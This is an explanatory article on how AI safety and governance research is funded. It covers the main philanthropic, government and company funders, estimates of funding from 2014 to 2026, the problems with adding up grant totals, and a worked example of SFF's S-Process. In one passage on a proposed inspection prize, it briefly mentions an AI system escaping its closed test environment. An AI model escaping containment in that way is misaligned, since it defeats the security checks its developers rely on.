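# How AI alignment and governance research is funded, and whom the funding serves

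## What is being funded, and who pays?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It consists of technical work on AI systems and research on the laws, institutions and agreements under which companies build and sell them. Foundations with money from technology fortunes pay for much of this research, and governments and AI companies also fund it. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, cites an estimate of about $9 million in worldwide funding for 2017. By September 2026, a single funder expected to commit over $1 billion within the year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

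### Four kinds of work

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. The checking is awkward to fund because a funder who wants visible results is asking for evidence that something does not happen. Most AI researchers succeed by showing that a system can do something, but alignment researchers have to show that nobody can make it do certain things. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore treats the 0.1% of cases in which a system fails a test as more informative than its score of 99.9%.

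One large alignment project is Resolution, a new organisation funded by a $160M grant from Coefficient Giving and led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its researchers plan to use AI systems to help develop mathematical theory about alignment, and to run small and medium-sized experiments alongside this work. They hope to become more confident that a system is aligned, or to find out why that is hard.

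Governance research is work on the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that could steer how AI is developed and used. Some of it is legal scholarship and some is close to diplomacy. For example, the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The companies would check for security risks before a model's release, such as a system escaping its closed test environment. The grants platform Manifund describes the prize in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders last updated on 1 November 2026.

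Capabilities research is meant mainly to make AI systems more capable. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a very large language model released in 2020, to predict the next word of internet text, and it turned out to be good at many tasks.

Field-building covers spending on training, careers, events and new organisations, but not on research itself. BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a training organisation. It now also gives grants of up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens).

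### Why the boundaries are in dispute

GPT-3 predicted text, which is different from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's attempt to make the model follow instructions through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers hired by OpenAI wrote examples of good answers to customers' prompts, then ranked several of the model's own answers. The researchers turned these preferences into a reward signal and adjusted the model to increase its reward, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI reported that the hired raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and that InstructGPT made up facts less often.

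This is alignment research by the definition above, since the model did more of what its users wanted. It is also product development, because it gave the company a small model that people liked better than one a hundred times its size. Some safety researchers think the technique did real damage, because it helped turn language models into a mass-market product and so drew a lot of money into capabilities research. Its defenders reply that someone would have done the same work eventually, that the underlying models mattered more to commercial success, and that researchers can't get far with the harder alignment problems until they have working solutions to the simple ones. Much of the disagreement is about how long the industry would have taken without the technique, which there is no good way to measure.

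*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely chat models' rankings on various safety tests matched their ranking on general capabilities. The capabilities ranking came from a single score that combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning (the first principal component, the weighted sum along which the models differ most). The correlation with this score was 78.7% for MT-Bench, an alignment test that uses a language model to grade conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Ordinary capabilities tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two alignment tests were not measuring anything very distinct from capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

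The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the finding is stronger evidence against the two tests than against alignment research as a whole. A failure that appears once in ten thousand conversations, or only when someone tries to provoke it, barely affects the result of a popularity vote. Still, a company could have raised its alignment score on either test just by training a bigger model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a stricter standard that a funder could apply, which is to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety and check whether the balance between them has improved.

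The totals vary widely depending on where people draw these lines. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving's figure for the same year is $168 million, fourteen times as much, but it covers technical safety, security and field-building together, so both figures can be right.

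*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how AI safety researchers and researchers who study fairness, privacy and other present-day harms both use the word "alignment", but with different motives and scope. The 2025 funding survey excludes the second group's work.

### The payers

Philanthropic funders expect no financial return. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest. Its main source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz, so both funders now draw partly on his fortune.

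Governments pay through research agencies and specialised institutes such as UK AISI, which tests models and funds outside research. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly fund university work on AI safety through the AI Forge programme.

AI companies employ their own safety researchers and pay them out of revenue and investors' capital. Outsiders have to estimate the cost. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* multiplies the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover everything else a researcher needs.

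The same companies also fund researchers elsewhere. Leading developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on sanctions among interacting AI systems among the grantees. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a far bigger source of this kind of funding, and its wealth depends on the company's value.

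Universities contribute salaries, buildings and doctoral students. But a university's name on a paper is poor evidence of who paid for the research, since philanthropists probably funded most of the well-known academic safety groups, according to the 2025 survey.

Investors fund for-profit firms that work on safety, and usually expect a return. Some funders combine investing with philanthropy. Halcyon Futures makes both grants and venture investments. Coefficient Giving also invests in AI safety companies, but it said in October 2026 that by default the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither it nor Good Ventures has a financial stake in companies that would be affected by the AI policy work it funds. More money may follow. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, mentions dozens of philanthropists who hope to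 put tens of billions of dollars into grants and impact investments over several years.

### How the money moves

The money a funder has promised (its commitments) can far exceed the money it has paid out (its disbursements). By late September 2026, according to a press report that Manifund cites, the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved grant agreements for over $750 million, and disbursed nearly $200 million. Some commitments also carry conditions. Of the $160 million for Resolution, $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs.

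General support is money that the recipient may spend as it chooses, such as the $25.6 million that Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot over three years. A project grant pays for specified work. In a request for proposals, a funder publishes the topics it will pay for and invites applications. Coefficient Giving's governance call, *Request for Proposals*, closed in January 2026. Granted AI, a grants listing service, counted six areas in the call, ranging from legal liability to international cooperation.

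Regranting means giving a budget to people or organisations who then choose the final recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with about 40 people, each with roughly $400,000–500,000 to give. Regranting can inflate funding totals, because the same dollar may be counted once when the first funder gives it and again when the regranter does.

In a pooled fund, several donors pay in and one body makes the grants. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with other governments, foundations and companies, is a loose version, since AISI's *Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of over £27 million to more than 60 projects. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the pool, about a fifth, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

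A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays in, normally takes the tax deduction straight away, and recommends grants later, perhaps years later. Money in the account has been donated but has not yet reached any researcher.

Compute credits let a research group use a cloud company's computers up to a stated value. The UK government says Amazon's cloud business offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in credits. Researchers can use credits to run experiments but not to pay rent, and the credits may cost the company much less than their face value.

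### One group's year

A hypothetical six-person group illustrates what this funding pays for. Its figures use the survey's rule of thumb that a researcher costs an organisation about twice their gross salary.

| Item | Cost in the year |
|---|---|
| Salaries: five researchers at $180,000, one operations manager at $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions, at 30% of salaries | $300,000 |
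| Computing: rented processors and paid use of commercial models | $400,000 |
| Rent, insurance, accounting and legal advice | $220,000 |
| Travel and events | $80,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 |

Suppose that in January a foundation commits $3 million to a research group as general support over two years, and pays half immediately. A government fund awards the group a $400,000 project grant for one set of experiments, plus $100,000 in compute credits. The group's budget balances, but the cash arrives unevenly. If the government fund pays monthly in arrears against progress reports, as the Alignment Project normally does, the group has to pay each month's salaries from the foundation's money until the government payment arrives.

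Overhead covers the costs that belong to no single project. Here it consists of the operations manager ($130,000 with taxes and benefits) and rent and professional services ($220,000), which together make up 17.5% of the budget. The project's fair share would be $70,000. If the government fund caps overhead at 10% of the grant, as the Foresight Institute did in a recent call, the project contributes only $40,000, and general support has to cover the other $30,000.

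By December, the foundation can truthfully report a $3 million grant, of which it has paid out $1.5 million. The group has used $2 million worth of resources, including $100,000 in non-cash resources.

More money does not necessarily mean more researchers. A 20% pay rise would cost this group $260,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, without adding any researchers. Such a rise is realistic. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing, and Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms but acknowledges that it cannot match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Computing can affect a budget even more than pay. The survey found that total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a laboratory that runs experiments on AI models.

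### Whom the research can serve

Researchers benefit most directly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a research group's announcement, lists competitive, long-term positions first among the things the money will make possible. Donors get work on the problems they care about, and may also gain influence or protect their investments.

AI companies gain methods that improve their products, and they also benefit from shared knowledge of dangers. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) compare this sharing to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. Ren and colleagues report a more sceptical argument, that much of what is called alignment is "business alignment", which fits models to commercial tasks such as summarising and writing code.

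Governments want to know what AI systems could do to national security and how to test them. They may also want obedient systems for worse reasons. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could deliberately misuse alignment methods, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) extends the worry to catastrophic misuse by anyone with fine control over a powerful model. *Position* still gives reasons to continue alignment research, citing reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and the growing autonomy of AI systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes searching for safety methods that do not give anyone such fine control.

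The harms that matter to people alive today include unsafe chatbots and the unequal effects of AI across countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a 2026 Coefficient Giving call that offered $10–30 million for work on health and wellbeing, particularly for people in poorer countries. Much of the alignment field, however, grew out of the fear of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligent system could end humanity and prevent future generations from existing. Future people cannot fund research, vote on it or complain about it, so others have to judge what they need.

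How far present and future interests diverge depends partly on when AI powerful enough to transform society arrives. Coefficient Giving and Resolution both think it may arrive within a few years. If it does, most of the people a catastrophe would kill are already alive, so funders have less need to choose between today's public and future people. If it is many decades away, they do have to choose between them.

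One project can also serve several of these groups at once, so a philanthropist or taxpayer needs to know not just whether an AI company benefits from a grant, but whether it would have paid for the work anyway. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to make its models follow instructions, but it has less reason to pay for finding a rare failure that its customers would never notice.

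## How much money does the research receive?

Philanthropic funders gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are sums of the rows in a funder table that Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. The table leaves out government funding and the money AI companies spend on their own safety researchers, and much of its 2026 column is targets that funders may not meet.

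### The early estimates

In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did almost all the work on AI safety and spent $1.75 million between them, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending across the field rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme. The estimate for 2017 was $10.5 million, which its author called a very loose guess. Later writers often give the 2017 figure as about $9 million.

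These figures cover only organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligent machines. The author counted money in the year when the work took place, even if the funder announced the grant earlier, and assumed that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000. The author also notes that a researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without getting ten times as much done.

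Stephen McAleese's survey, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, cites estimates of spending on reducing AI risk in 2019 and 2020. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum, spent about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that spending from all sources was between $10 million and $50 million in 2020.

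### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed that November when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. For comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. The Future Fund's grants ranged from $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference to $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant.

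FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and grantees had to return many of the donations received after 11 August. A group that had used a grant to hire people in September could therefore owe money it had already spent on salaries. Even the $32 million may be too high, since the fund may not have paid all its earlier grants in full.

When FTX collapsed, the field mostly lost money it had expected but not yet received. Charities in the effective altruism movement had been expecting several hundred million dollars a year from FTX's founders, across all their causes. In 2023 a new fund called Lightspeed Grants, paid for mainly by Jaan Tallinn, set out to distribute $5 million and received about 600 applications, though nobody knows how many of them deserved funding.

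### Growth since 2023

The survey's figures for 2023 add up to roughly $125 million, though the survey gives no total itself. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants, about $4.3 million. The survey's other estimates are $32 million for companies, $11 million for academic research (including a National Science Foundation programme) and $2 million for smaller donors.

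McAleese's later table for 2024 totals $111.2 million, which is lower than the 2023 total because it omits the companies' own research. Without the companies, the 2023 total is about $93 million, so funding probably grew.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) puts its 2024 total at $168 million, including security and field-building, which is more than McAleese found for the whole field. He searched grant data for work on the risks of advanced AI and put the funder's share at $63.6 million. The figures for SFF show a similar gap. McAleese classed $13.2 million of its 2024 grants as AI safety, while SFF's chart shows $41 million for all its giving that year.

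A growth rate calculated from McAleese's number to Coefficient Giving's would therefore be misleading. Coefficient's own figures are better evidence of growth because they describe the same portfolio each year. It committed $351 million in 2025 and said in September 2026 that it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, about six times as much as in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

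| Year | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending on extinction risk from AI (Centre for Effective Altruism) |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a forecast made in February 2017 |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruism spending on AI safety |
| 2023 | About $125 million | Sum of the survey's figures, including $32 million for companies |
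| 2024 | $111 million | McAleese's table of grants, without companies' own research |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments by Coefficient Giving alone |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, as a forecast made in September 2026 |

Some of this growth reflects the timing of commitments. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended a $68 million grant covering three years and another of more than $70 million covering two. A count of commitments puts the whole $68 million in the first year, while the 2017 article's method would put about $23 million in each of the three years. Long grants also distorted earlier totals. Open Philanthropy's spending for 2021 includes $11 million that a Berkeley research centre was to receive over five years.

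Coefficient is deliberately committing the money early because it expects transformative AI soon and thinks an organisation can do more with money now than with the same amount in two years, since hiring and planning take time. This is a good reason to give quickly, but committing early also means that new commitments could fall after 2026 without any grantee having less to spend.

### Manifund's table

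The table below lists Manifund's 13 funders, with a column explaining where each 2026 figure comes from.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m | A target on a page that Longview has since removed |
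| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | No figure | $100m | A target; it had raised over $60m by August |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Grants from its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons, a shared grant round for several donors | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for a first round with no published results |
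| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Grants up to 1 November, scaled up to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, set up by a German investor | No figure | $10m | One year's share of €50m promised over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations up to 1 November, scaled up to a full year |
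| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left over from its predecessor |

The 2025 column totals $566 million, and Coefficient supplied 72% of it. Its share drops to 54% in the 2026 column, even though its giving more than doubles, because the other funders' giving rises from $157 million to $852 million.

That would be a big change for a field that has long depended on one funder, but it rests on some of the weakest numbers in the table. A more cautious estimate would count $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation, roughly what it said in June it was finalising, and the $60 million Astralis had raised by August, and would keep Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels. The total then falls to about $1.48 billion and Coefficient's share rises to 67%. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November. Without its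 $130 million, Coefficient's share would be 74%, a little higher than in 2025. Coefficient's $1 billion is also a forecast, but Coefficient had committed a third of that amount in a single month.

More money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) tied a possible $40 billion a year to two stock-market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) mentions that Anthropic has since listed and asks how exposed safety funding is to a crash in AI companies' value.

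### Why the sums mislead

The same dollar can appear in two rows of the table because some funders regrant money from others. For example, BlueDot passes on money from Coefficient, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left and is passing most of it through Lightcone Commons, so that money counts towards both the Lightcone row and the Transformative AI Fund row.

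Manifund thinks the overlap makes little difference to the total, and the arithmetic supports this. Even if every dollar from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund were also counted in another row, the excess would be $68 million, less than 4% of the 2026 total. Double counting was a bigger problem when the field was smaller. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so McAleese had to subtract that share before adding the two funders' totals together.

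Unpublished grants matter much more. In mid-October 2026, the public lists for the two Coefficient funds that Manifund tracks showed 88 grants for the year so far, worth $287 million. Coefficient had committed more than that in August alone. Its $160 million grant to Resolution was still missing from the lists three months after the announcement. Totals for past years can also change. The 2025 total for one of the funds fell by $12 million in the two weeks to 1 October, apparently because someone had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

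Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 combines $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. Neither figure is wrong, but the $58 million difference is nearly as much as the second-largest funder in the table gave that year.

Some of the 2026 figures include money that has been promised but not yet paid, or that is for other causes. The OpenAI Foundation aims to invest over $1 billion within a year across all its programmes, and it counts a grant towards that goal once it has approved the agreement, even if the recipient has not yet been paid. The part of the foundation's work that Manifund counts as AI safety also includes defences against biological and cyber attacks, and research on how AI affects young people. Macroscopic's $100 million is the maximum for all its causes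 combined, including animal welfare.

Funding can also fall short of expectations or exceed them. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but it seems never to have provided the money, and the promise is no longer on its website. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. By contrast, SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons expected its first round to distribute $15–25 million, then raised its forecast to about $45 million.

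Manifund also runs Trace, a database that tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by 1 November. It includes rough estimates for funders that do not report their giving, on the view that a guess is more useful than a blank. AI does most of the sorting of grants by cause. Trace lists an estimated $25 million in 2026 giving from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but Manifund's own table lists $40 million.

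Even after a donation is made, the money may take years to reach researchers. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, several times what the field had spent in any year up to then. McAleese left the donation out of his chart. The institute's list of grants for 2025 totals $7.08 million.

### What the totals leave out

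AI companies' spending on their own safety research is the hardest to estimate. McAleese's $32 million estimate covers DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller London firm. He assumed each had between 5 and 40 safety staff, on typical salaries of $150,000–360,000 before other costs. Allowing for uncertainty in these guesses, his range was $19–54 million. He thought the estimate was probably too low, because companies use more computing than nonprofits.

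His estimate is certainly out of date. It was based on Anthropic having 164 employees, but the company took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. Its draft prospectus for investors did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and considers it a conservative estimate. The company also says that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research relies more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of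 its AI R&D work* (2026).

Turning the percentage into dollars requires a guess about how much of Anthropic's computing goes to research. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), but that includes running Claude for customers. If a third of it went to research and development, and if the July week was typical, safety work would have used about $180 million of computing in six months. This figure is only illustrative, since the true fraction could be well above or below a third. Still, it is more than five times McAleese's estimate for four companies over a full year, and it excludes salaries.

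If other leading companies do anything similar, in-house research could rival all the philanthropic funding in Manifund's table. But each company decides what to call safety work, and some of that work is also product development.

Universities' contribution is also hard to estimate. McAleese's figures range from $220,000 a year, counting only academics connected to effective altruism, to $64 million, counting other academics too. His best guess is about $1 million a year in normal times. Another analysis he cites gives a much higher figure, roughly equal to everything the effective altruism movement spends on AI safety. Its argument is that academia is so large, and does so much work on related topics such as the reliability of AI systems, that its contribution is substantial even when heavily discounted for relevance.

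### Comparison with AI investment

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were planning about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Capital spending buys long-lasting assets, in this case mainly data centres and the chips inside them. The planned amount is about $390 for every dollar in Manifund's 2026 total. The same companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, or roughly $720 for every dollar of that year's safety funding. On these numbers, safety funding is growing faster than AI investment, if funders keep their promises.

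The ratio shows roughly how small the field is, but it does not compare spending on safety with spending on making AI more capable. A data centre built in 2026 will run for years, and much of its work will be answering customers' questions, storing files or serving advertisements. Investors, unlike philanthropists, also expect to get their money back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for only about 20–30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own around another third, but their AI laboratories use much less because Google also rents computing to outside customers.

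The ratio is also inconsistent in how it counts safety research. When a safety team at Google runs an experiment, the chips it uses count as AI investment, but the work adds nothing to the philanthropic total.

Anthropic's 6% is closer to a fair comparison because it measures safety computing as a share of all research and development computing in the same week. That week, the company used about $16 of computing on other research and development for every $1 on safety. Anthropic is only one company, though, and it advertises its concern for safety, so the industry as a whole may well devote a smaller share to safety.

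Counting publications requires no financial data, but the closest thing to a recent count covers only three companies. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI and, more slightly, at DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic.

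Readers quickly pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of work on the natural sciences, which makes its safety share look smaller. The most serious objection was that companies seldom publish research that would help competitors build better models, while many of them publish their safety research freely. A company could therefore publish mostly safety papers while spending most of its research budget on capabilities.

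## How do philanthropic funders choose what to support?

Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If the $1.85 billion in Manifund's 2026 column were divided equally among them, each would have between $31 million and $62 million to give away in a year. Funders' methods differ a lot. At Coefficient Giving, one employee investigates a grant and usually needs only one colleague's approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) feeds the judgements of a dozen part-time evaluators into a computer program. Other funders rely on regranting.

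### The reasoning many funders share

Many of these funders compare problems with a formula that became popular in the effective altruism movement:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase the resources going to the problem, so it falls as a field grows.

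Suppose solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, and 1% more resources solves 0.1% of it. If the field spends $10 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 10% increase, which solves 1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. If the field spends $100 million a year, the same $1 million is a 1% increase and does only 1 unit of good.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety may more than triple between 2025 and 2026. By this formula, an extra dollar would then do less than a third as much good as it did in 2025, unless the problem has become more important or easier to make progress on. Funders who now expect powerful AI within a few years could argue that acting immediately has become more important. The formula estimates only the value of the next dollar, so a funder deciding how much to spend in total has to guess how quickly the returns fall.

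The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small grantmaker, explains in *Our grantmaking process* that it considers how an applicant would use additional money, not just how cost-effective the existing work is. A laboratory with an excellent record may already have enough money for its best ideas.

Funders weigh each possible outcome by its likelihood. A project with a 5% chance of doing 100 units of good has an expected value of 5 units, so it ranks above a project certain to do 4. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund therefore accepts a high risk of failure where success could be very valuable, and compares itself to a venture capital firm. SFF also describes its approach as "hits-based".

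A funder also has to guess what other funders will do. If Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient's money, would have paid for a project anyway, another donor's grant to that project mostly saves Good Ventures money. Good Ventures is often happy for smaller donors to leave such projects to it and instead fund work it won't support.

### Coefficient Giving's procedure

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications, according to Manifund. A grantmaker may take up a proposal from an open call, renew an existing grantee's funding, or see a need for a new organisation and look for someone to start it. The grantmaker investigates the plan, often revises it with the applicant, and recommends an amount. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant then needs active approval from one other person.

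The proposal also has to meet Coefficient's bar, the least good per dollar it will accept, which depends on what else the money could do. Coefficient expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, so a rejection doesn't mean the grantmaker thought the work was useless.

In spring 2026, two senior staff at Coefficient, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate, led a project to speed up this process. Coefficient shortened its investigations, moved decisions closer to the grantmakers who knew most about each case, and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, benefited from the change. He wanted to set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and Coefficient approved an initial $10 million twelve days after first speaking with him.

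Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation. Coefficient says it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. Most of its grants above $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

A grantmaker can evaluate Tsimerman and Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's leader, quickly because their published work reveals a good deal about them. Speed is riskier when the founder is unknown or the plan might do harm, and a second reviewer is one of the few people who can catch a mistake before the money goes out. Coefficient has limited its exposure to both Tsimerman and Resolution. Tsimerman's $10 million is a first instalment, and about a third of Resolution's grant depends on its hiring and its need for computing.

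Coefficient has also been moving from open calls towards recruiting founders. In 2025 it ran a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. By September 2026 it was planning for transformative AI within a few years, and many of the organisations it wanted did not exist. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team of its AI grantmakers, said in May that it had closed one open call so that staff could work on creating new organisations, though he would have preferred to do both. The gaps he listed included a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology for verifying international agreements.

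Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched on 9 September 2026, is a call for people to found such organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea, $2 million to $20 million to start up, and $20 million to $200 million or more to grow. Coefficient particularly hopes to attract staff of leading AI companies. There is no deadline, and Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-generated.

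Recruiting founders can fill gaps that no applicant has proposed to fill, but it also makes the field depend more on Coefficient's view of what is missing. According to Manifund, Coefficient's remaining open calls for proposals on 1 November covered training, events and similar field-building, so a researcher with an unusual project had fewer ways to apply for its funding than a year earlier.

### The S-Process

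SFF publishes recommendations but does not pay out grants itself. A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), whose main client is Jaan Tallinn, runs the process. The "S" stands for simulation, because the software simulates many ways in which a funder could delegate decisions to evaluators, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains. It works roughly like this:

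1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant they want to fund. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar, never rises, and reaches zero at the amount beyond which more money would be useless.
2. The evaluators read one another's notes, discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to express how much the funder values letting each of them direct the first dollar and how quickly that value falls.
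4. The software takes a small slice of the funder's money, such as $1,000, and assigns it to the evaluator whose curve is highest. The slice then goes to the applicant whom that evaluator values most at that moment.
5. The software updates all the curves and repeats the last step until the money is gone.
6. The funder makes final adjustments.

In an invented example, a funder has $600,000 and the software allocates it in slices of $100,000. The evaluators are Ada and Ben, and the applicants are a laboratory, a policy institute and a training course. The table below shows the value each evaluator puts on an applicant's first dollar, and how much that value falls with every $100,000 the applicant receives from anyone.

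| Evaluator | Laboratory | Policy institute | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10, falling by 2 | 7, falling by 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 8, falling by 2 | 3, falling by 1 | 9, falling by 3 |

The funder trusts Ada slightly more. Her curve starts at 10 and Ben's at 8.5, and each falls by 1 for every $100,000 that the evaluator directs.

| Slice | Who directs it | That evaluator's current values | Who receives it |
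|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada (10 against 8.5) | Laboratory 10, institute 7, course 0 | Laboratory |
| 2 | Ada (9 against 8.5) | Laboratory 8, institute 7, course 0 | Laboratory |
| 3 | Ben (8.5 against 8) | Laboratory 4, institute 3, course 9 | Course |
| 4 | Ada (8 against 7.5) | Laboratory 6, institute 7, course 0 | Institute |
| 5 | Ben (7.5 against 7) | Laboratory 4, institute 2, course 6 | Course |
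| 6 | Ada (7 against 6.5) | Laboratory 6, institute 5, course 0 | Laboratory |

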